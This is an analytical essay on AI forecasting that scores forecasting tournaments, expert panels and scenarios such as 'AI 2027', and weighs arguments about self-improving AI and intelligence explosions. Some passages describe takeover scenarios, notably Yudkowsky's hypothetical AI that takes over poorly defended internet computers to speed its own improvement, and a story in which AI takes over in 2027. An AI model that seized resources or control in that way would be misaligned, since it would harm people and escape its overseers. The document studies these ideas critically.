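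The same rules can do very badly when progress comes in jumps. A forecast of no change would have missed the olympiad gold. On 29 June 2022, someone extending the flat trend on MATH would have forecast about 7 percent for the next year. A day later, after Minerva, the same method would have given 85.1 percent. The actual score was 69.6 percent. So although trend extrapolation is hard to beat over many questions, it is a poor guide to a single benchmark with two data points.

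The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but its correlations with forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero. The results therefore give no reason to dismiss low estimates of the danger from AI by people who failed to predict the olympiad gold, or high estimates by people who overrated hydrogen. However, the scores are only a rough measure of skill because they rest on 38 questions on mixed subjects, and rough measurement pulls a correlation towards zero even where a real connection exists.

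### Forecasts for 2025

Many forecasters in the next large survey expected AI to advance quickly. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected predictions for the end of the year from 421 people, most of whom it had reached through social media and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

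| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
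| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose scores the organisers later took into account. These forecasters did well on the benchmarks, and much better than Hypermind's had in 2022. They missed by a wide margin only on Cybench. Judging by the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, some had relied on a feeling that the test was hard and had not extended the trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Some forecasters who expected high scores also didn't do the arithmetic, and predicted RE-Bench scores above the test's maximum of about 1.82.

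Extending the trend produced revenue forecasts that were too low. Many respondents doubled or tripled a starting figure that was already out of date. Even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year. The median forecast for public concern, however, was about three times too high. Respondents who thought advanced AI would arrive by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate.

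The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median forecaster put the chance at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these median forecasts was 0.26, about what a forecast of 50 percent each time would get. For the weapons rating, many forecasters argued that a model would struggle to devise a new kind of threat, and as far as Epoch AI knows they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated that possibility.

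Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in this survey. In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts for the year, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores some of them early. By March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could complete was clearly too low. By the summer, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed wrong, though this was less certain on closer inspection.

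### A panel that revises its forecasts

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed the same people repeatedly in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results from 339 experts. Their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to the question from experts, superforecasters and the public, collected in August and September 2025. For 2030, the median was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters.

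Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 40 percent for 2030 but only 2 percent for 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains why. The question counts a problem as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. For the one problem solved before the survey, recognition took seven years. Even a correct proof published in 2026 would therefore be too late to count for 2027, and if recognition took seven years again, too late for 2030 as well. The panel's 20 percent may therefore reflect these rules rather than a failure to imagine a machine doing great mathematics.

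Mayland forecast the growth of driverless taxis by extrapolating a trend and then checking the result. Driverless taxis provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Doubling that share every year gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030, which are exactly his medians. He then did what forecasters call a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. A relaxed regulator and a sudden expansion by Tesla would have made it too low, and a bad accident followed by new rules would have made it too high. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3 percent.

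LEAP asked what share of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The experts' average answer, 23 percent, is one of the panel's best-known numbers, and the institute presented it as the probability of rapid progress. But an expected share of panellists can differ widely from a probability. For example, an expert who is certain that 23 percent of panellists will choose "rapid progress" would put the probability that most of them choose it at zero.

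In April and May 2026 the panel answered a question from its first survey again, on how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but some individual answers moved by more than a point, with 15 percent of participants raising theirs and 11 percent lowering theirs by that much.

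The superforecasters moved further, and on some questions they now expect earlier dates than the experts do. Their median year for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work was 2047, against 2050 for the experts, both assuming it arrives this century. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In 2022, superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts. The two panels differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the superforecasters' earlier doubts were not fixed.

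Even these revised forecasts were soon out of date. The panellists predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person up to about three and a half hours, with an 80 percent success rate. METR, which measures this, had already published a figure of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Forecasts that keep moving one way deserve some suspicion, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, as Steinhardt considered doing in 2022. But forecasts can also keep moving one way because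 people take in a single surprise at different speeds.

The wording of these surveys affects the forecasts as much as the news does. In the later survey, the researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after their date for machines that do every task better than people. That is a long time for employers to keep paying people for work that machines do better, even allowing for the time needed to adopt new machines. Such surveys are also difficult to score. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades 32 milestones from a survey of researchers, calls it hard and subjective to decide exactly when AI first achieved something.

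LEAP has since asked about the best and worst outcomes AI might bring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers gains such as ten extra years of life expectancy. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration. Forecasts on questions like these will not resolve for a long time.

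In February 2026 the institute also published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has an obvious interest in how their views are read, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for them. By the summer the institute had reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but this doesn't settle what the superforecasters had meant.

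### Caution, base rates or ignorance

None of these researchers measured how imaginative their forecasters were. The superforecasters gave the olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance, even though the question described the event and a computer winning a mathematics medal is not hard to picture. If they failed to imagine something, it was how a machine could do it, or how soon.

Forecasters' ignorance of the field explains part of the record. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Minerva's score of 50.3 percent was published at about that time, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* suggests that the superforecasters had missed it while the experts may have known. The superforecasters' later forecasts were much higher. If they raised them because they had heard of the result, they had lacked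 information, however well they could imagine such progress.

Forecasters may also have underestimated AI progress because they relied on base rates. A forecaster who starts from how rarely dramatic things happen will do well on nuclear attacks but badly on the first technology in decades to move this fast. General caution fits the evidence less well, because it should have lowered the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture too. Some of Hypermind's errors may have come from its website. A participant recalled that the first version limited how wide a range people could enter, and suspected that showing current scores beside the question drew uninformed forecasters towards low numbers.

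To tell these explanations apart, organisers would need to ask forecasters beforehand which routes to the result they had considered and which recent papers they knew. They could then check whether forecasters who had considered more routes did better than others with the same knowledge. Steinhardt's list for MATH is the closest existing record, but it comes from one research group. Even such a tournament would miss the most complete failures of imagination, because nobody can write a question about a development they haven't thought of.

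### The data behind the trends

Trend extrapolation is hard to beat, but it depends on having enough data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether the public data are adequate, using 62 AI systems and evidence up to August 2026. A common way to forecast AI is to relate what systems can do to the computing power used to train them. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of that computing power and a METR measurement of the length of task they could complete. Companies that keep their models closed seldom disclose the computing power, and Costa found no figure for any of the closed models from 2026 in the sample. METR's measurements covered none of the 35 models with downloadable weights.

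METR supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements. Costa doesn't fault METR for this, but results that rest on the same tasks and methods share the same errors, so they confirm one another much less than independent results would. Costa chose the sample, which leaves out some known systems, so these percentages describe only the sample.

Benchmarks change as well. When METR replaced the first version of its test with a second, seven systems had results on both. Costa compared them on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, and found that one step on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 steps on the new one. A trend that doubled every six months on the old test would then appear to double every five months on the new one. Joining the two series into a single line would therefore show an acceleration caused only by the change of test.

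Costa's estimate of 1.2 has a large uncertainty because it comes from only seven systems. The range runs from 1.02, which would hardly matter, to 1.39. A similar comparison of six systems on MMLU and its harder successor gave values from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on the mathematical scale. Costa estimates that researchers would need roughly 23 to 31 systems with results on both versions to detect a 10 percent distortion reliably, about four times as many as either comparison had.

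## Thought experiments about AI that improves itself

Measured trends describe AI systems that people have built and improved. Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff think AI systems will soon do the improving themselves, which nobody could measure until very recently. Both these forecasters and their critics have therefore relied heavily on imagined examples.

The best-known argument, by the mathematician I. J. Good, is about six decades old. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The whole argument takes two sentences as quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024).

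Good's stated premises are that somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine and that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An intelligence explosion also requires that better designs exist, that each improvement helps enough with finding the next, and that each round of design takes little time and money.

Suppose every machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself. After 73 rounds, the latest machine is about a thousand times as capable as the first. Now suppose each gain is only four-fifths as large as the one before: 10 percent, 8 percent, 6.4 percent and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 63 percent more capable than the first. Even in the first case, the thousandfold gain would take about 17 months if each round took a week, and 73 years if each took a year.

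### A company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

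Hanson opened with his own thought experiment, in which a venture capitalist reads a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company will keep its best tools to itself, use them to make still better ones, and emerge only when it can "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

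The closest attempt Hanson knew of was by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team's AI should be any different.

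Engelbart's failure is weak evidence by itself. If such tools had given his team a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, it would still have failed 90 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if they had given it no chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so someone who had assigned the first possibility a 10 percent probability would lower it to about 9 percent. Hanson's explanation of the failure matters more, because it draws on how innovation has gone in many other cases.

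Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart's tools "flabbergasting", because the tools improved but the brains using them stayed the same. He argued that an AI that could rewrite itself would improve the intelligence making the improvements, and compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 5 percent a year, $100 grows to $600 in a century if the owner sets the interest aside, and to about $13,000 if the owner reinvests it. He expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Hanson answered that economies already contain many such feedback loops, which usually add up to steady exponential growth.

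Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that would need 50 years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, finishes much sooner, and then has far more machines on which to run each further improvement. The outcome depends on how much computing power the AI starts with, and Yudkowsky allowed that an AI already using huge amounts of hardware might not take off merely by getting more. The largest AI systems of 2026 already fill data centres, so this scenario fits them badly.

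Yudkowsky's main evidence beyond thought experiments was evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, yet four chimpanzees cannot do what one person can. Yudkowsky thought this "lightly suggests" that a few changes to a mind can bring a sudden leap in ability. Hanson could not see how this showed that improvements would stay easy to find beyond the human level.

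### What counted as evidence

Hanson preferred to reason from past changes in growth rates. By his account, growth had sped up sharply about four times, with the arrival of animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, another speedup would probably come within a century. The change would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling in a week to a month.

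Hanson's forecast for the whole economy was itself bold, and Yudkowsky's takeoff was not necessarily faster. Hanson took him to mean about 60 doublings of capability in a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he meant growth of two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before the AI acquired nanotechnology, and he wrote elsewhere that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument just as well. Six orders of magnitude in two years is a doubling about every five weeks, slightly slower than the growth Hanson forecast. Their disagreement was over whether one machine would leave everyone else behind or many machines and firms would speed up together.

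They also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Hanson thought it far too easy to invent theories about the distant future, and trusted only ideas that had already worked on many familiar cases. Yudkowsky answered that past cases are a poor guide when the underlying causes change. Engineers with human brains produced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If engineers thought a million times faster, progress should speed up, however steady the old trend had been. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly objects that past cases are useful for correcting a known bias, such as optimism about deadlines, but that this doesn't justify relying on trends in general to predict the future.

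Yudkowsky says his method supports only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up", and gives no dates or rates. Hanson's method gives numbers, but they are based on four events, and he thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue.

Some of what they wrote can now be tested. Yudkowsky said it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself. Companies have developed language models in roughly this way. But he also argued that an AI able to do one demanding human job would be able to learn many others. Language models fit that claim better than they fit Hanson's view, given in a 2019 interview (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*), that intelligence consists mainly of many tools that are not fully general.

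In the same interview, Hanson still doubted a sudden takeoff, because most innovation consists of many small advances. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks like a very poor forecast now. His point about small advances could still be right, since they can come quickly.

### Thorstad's objections

IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes someone who attended a workshop on the subject and was struck that some people were confident the explosion would be fast while others were confident it would be slow. That person asked what the main limiting factor would be. The philosopher David Thorstad proposes several limiting factors in arguing against the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

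Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually slows down. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In late 2026, it is a little over eight billion.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteen-fold. This growing difficulty need not prevent an intelligence explosion, because capacity doubled about 21 times over the same period, or roughly two million-fold. If the chips had been doing the research, and a chip with twice the capacity did twice as much of it, effort would have grown two million-fold while the difficulty grew eighteen-fold, and progress would have accelerated enormously.

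Thorstad can reply with another of his objections, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Suppose each doubling of a chip's capacity increases its research ability by the amount it had at the start. After 21 doublings, the research effort would be 22 times as large, which is barely more than the increase in difficulty.

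The chess ratings give Thorstad little support, because a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Whether AI's ability to do research looks linear or exponential likewise depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a suitable measure that grows exponentially. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete is a candidate, but a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful in research.

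Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If a tenth of the process cannot go any faster, the whole can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest goes. He adds physical limits, such as transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, and Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections are strong against growth by many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against research that goes several times faster for a few years.

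Thorstad's stronger objection is to his opponents' evidence. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent systems, and cited Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

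The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more precise with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system improves itself with effort equal to its intelligence *I*, which starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. Its growth after that depends only on how recalcitrance changes.

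| Recalcitrance | Growth per year | Intelligence after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | I² | Infinite | – |
| Stays the same (1) | I | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| Rises with intelligence (I) | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Bostrom inferred that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, was falling. He supposed that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, under constant effort. As Thorstad points out, effort was not constant. It rose eighteen-fold, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising, at least for chips.

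### Research on human experts

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, tried to replace intuitions about superhuman minds with research on human expertise. People become experts by building detailed mental representations of their field, which requires practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get such feedback and become very good, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't get it, and their judgment improves little even with long experience.

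Experts also run simulations in their heads, but these seldom include more than about three causes and six steps. One economist predicted how Poland would fare after communism by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close factories. An AI could include thousands of variables and add a missing one whenever a prediction failed. There is probably room for improvement, since superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead.

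Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction put no meaningful ceiling on AI's abilities, and that AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The evidence for a high ceiling is better than the evidence for speed, which is that Sotala looked for a reason why the rise must take long and found none. The same research on expertise suggests a possible reason, because if skill requires feedback, an AI learning to predict governments has to wait for governments to act.

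To get around this problem, Sotala turned to mathematics and programming, where an AI can check its work immediately. He suggested in 2016 that programs combining formal proof with learned intuition might become superhuman mathematicians, and could then write better software for themselves. The first step looks much more plausible now that AI proves new theorems, but proving theorems is still a long way from predicting what a finance minister will do.

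### Slower researchers and faster ones

People find it hard to imagine what researchers could do if they thought 50 times faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, instead asks readers to imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as a real one but far fewer researchers and far less time. Most people would expect this company to make much less progress. By the same reasoning, a company with far more researchers, all working far faster, should make much more.

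The inference assumes that speeding researchers up helps about as much as slowing them down hurts. This assumption fails if research also involves waiting for experiments. In the invented figures below, a project today takes one year, half spent thinking and half spent waiting for experiments.

| Imagined company | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
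| Researchers think 50 times slower | 25 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Researchers think 50 times faster | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 50 times faster, and need a fifth of the experiments | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 times faster, but take up half the computers | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The slow company takes about 25 times as long as an ordinary one, but the fast company is only about twice as fast. A reader can therefore be right about the slow company and learn very little about the fast one. Even the twofold gain disappears if the fast company's AI researchers run on half of the computers that the experiments use. If better thinking lets them skip most of their experiments without taking those computers, they finish nine times as fast. Whether takeoff looks fast or slow in this example depends on how far thought can replace experiments, which readers can't learn by imagining a slow company.

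### Normal and abnormal technology

The same dispute about experiments appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the real world limits how fast AI can progress. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of driving. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, and societies will limit how many of these can be run.

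In its reply, the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took longer because AI learns less from each hour of driving, and the project sees no reason why this should last. It treats data efficiency as a quantity to include in a forecast, and expects it to improve.

Suppose machine learning improves so much that an AI learns to drive in 20 hours. Its makers still have to show that it is safe. If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars do no worse. With 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, that takes six years. With 100,000 cars it takes about three weeks, but someone has to allow 100,000 unproven cars onto the roads. Of the two delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, better learning removes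 the time needed to learn the task but not the time needed to show that the system is safe.

The AI Futures Project doubts that people will insist on proof. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval, and argues that the most eager users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It also focuses mainly on AI companies' own research, which regulators have little control over. So if hospitals turned out to be bolder than expected, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise their forecast a great deal and the AI Futures Project hardly at all. The reverse would be true if AI research turned out to depend heavily on scarce computing power.

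They also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can do. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting may be near its limit, but sees no reason to put that limit at the human level. It compares doing so to concluding from the fastest sprinter that nothing can exceed 25 miles an hour. The prediction about forecasting can be tested, unlike most claims in this debate. If AI only equals superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026, that fits both views, but a clear and lasting lead would count against Narayanan and Kapoor.

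### One technology at a time

Rapid progress in AI research would not necessarily mean equally rapid progress in other fields. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automates AI research, or at least finds no bottleneck that clearly prevents this. But many writers also predict nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two later. Epoch AI complains that these writers have thought a lot about how capable the AI might be and very little about how difficult such technologies are to build.

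It proposes that some researchers choose one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials. They would then state their assumptions about the AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. They would estimate the time or resources these workers would need, then vary the assumptions to see how the estimate changes.

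Epoch AI answers the objection that people have already done this. Economists have modelled what AI would do to total output, but output may be a poor guide to when a particular technology arrives. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories can. The closest example Epoch AI knows of is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

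Epoch AI offers two successes in response to people who think the future is too uncertain for such work. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they worked. Epoch AI admits that it selected these cases and that a list of failures might be less encouraging.

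The remaining objection is that nobody can model a mind far better than their own. Epoch AI suggests first imagining a billion AIs that are each only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

The argument works in only one direction, because smarter AIs might find a quicker way to do a job that a billion expert-level AIs could not finish in time. A workable design therefore sets an upper limit on how long the job should take, if the assumptions hold. To set a lower limit, researchers would have to identify steps that no design can avoid. If a technology needs ten experiments in a row, and each takes three months because cells must grow or materials must age, it will take at least two and a half years, however many AIs work on it. To dispute that limit, a critic would have to show that some of the experiments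 could run at the same time or be replaced by a simulation.

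## Detailed AI scenarios compared with what happened

Scenario forecasts, unlike most thought experiments about takeoff, commit to dates, and two well-known ones about AI are now old enough to score. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first alone in August 2021, when he was at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He later worked at OpenAI and then led the team that published the second, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. By the conjunction rule, neither was likely to come true in every detail, but one can still check how much of each came true, and when.

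### One year at a time

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, and treated each year's events as fact when he wrote the next. He pointed out that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He kept steps that seemed implausible to him when he could think of nothing better, and he expected the world to diverge from his story quickly.

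He wrote more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For 2022 and 2023, he predicted chatbots that people would pay to talk to, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue to cover them. For 2024, he predicted that the United States and China would fight over chips with export controls. He expected that in 2025 companies would stop competing to build bigger models and would instead let them run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of several copies that divide up a task. AI assistants would finally become useful for serious work in 2026. All of this happened in some form, though not always in the year he gave.

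*AI 2027* naturally takes a favorable view of the earlier scenario. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), written by someone else, scores 35 of the scenario's predictions for its first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

With ambiguous predictions excluded, as Karnofsky did for the science-fiction writers, 73 percent of Kokotajlo's were right, compared with 44 percent of Asimov's. But Asimov was looking at least 30 years ahead and Kokotajlo at most three and a half. The scorer also spent only about an hour on Kokotajlo's predictions, judged them mostly by intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

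Another scorer might have produced a different table. The evaluation lists Kokotajlo's claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among his most impressive predictions. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) presents the same claim to him as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year.

### Propaganda, chips and a board game

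Kokotajlo was most wrong about AI propaganda. In his scenario for 2026, a few rival systems of censorship and propaganda have divided up the internet, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have created a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment system. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. In 2021, technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he assumed they would continue with better tools and their opponents would leave. Instead, many companies moderated less, and some changed sides.

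He added that the propaganda might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people running it don't publish their results. That is possible, but if undetected propaganda counts as confirmation, no evidence could refute the prediction. His prediction of separate ideological internets can be checked, and those have not appeared. Collier remarks that even people who doubted AI's abilities expected it to flood the world with misinformation. This was easy to imagine in 2021 because the news was already full of stories about misinformation.

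Kokotajlo also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* found seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that optimists about AI tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted there would be no self-driving cars. But driverless taxis were carrying a small share of American passengers by the end of 2024, so this example shows only that he could also be too cautious.

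Kokotajlo was right that AI assistants would arrive but wrong about how companies would build them. He expected companies to train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and he predicted that AI would play it as well as human experts in 2025. An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, at least against people who did not know they were playing a machine. But companies went on to train their assistants on mathematics, programming and web research instead, and the game-playing companions he had imagined cost too much to run for the revenue they would bring. He says he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side.

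### The likeliest steps and the typical path

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used much the same method with more people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the complete draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

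Choosing the most likely next step every time may not produce a typical path. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but it comes up only 0.6 percent of the time, while ten tosses include three, four or five tails about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, someone who always writes down the most likely next event will produce a history without surprises, although real history usually has some.

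The method can also make a story run too fast, because a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose that each of ten steps in a story independently has a 40 percent chance of taking one month, a 30 percent chance of taking three and a 30 percent chance of taking six. A story that gives each step its most likely duration, one month, lasts ten months. But the average total is 31 months, and the chance that every step takes one month is about 1 in 10,000.

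Something similar may have happened in 2021. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that his median date in 2021 was about 2029, but that in his unfinished continuation of the story, AI took over in 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected nothing dramatic for 20 years had found the published part plausible without noticing where it was heading.

*AI 2027* uses "modal year" for 2027 to mean the most likely year by any path, not the year reached by following the most likely steps. Its forecasters' medians were later, so a delay of a year or so would not show that their forecasts were wrong. They also doubted many of the details. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his colleagues had given perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to AI systems adopting the particular goals described in their story. He said any specific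 goal would have been unlikely because there are so many possibilities.

### The authors grade themselves

If events roughly follow a dated scenario but arrive late, forecasters can estimate how much slower progress has been than predicted and delay the remaining dates proportionally. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the first nine months and concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Individual results varied widely.

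| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
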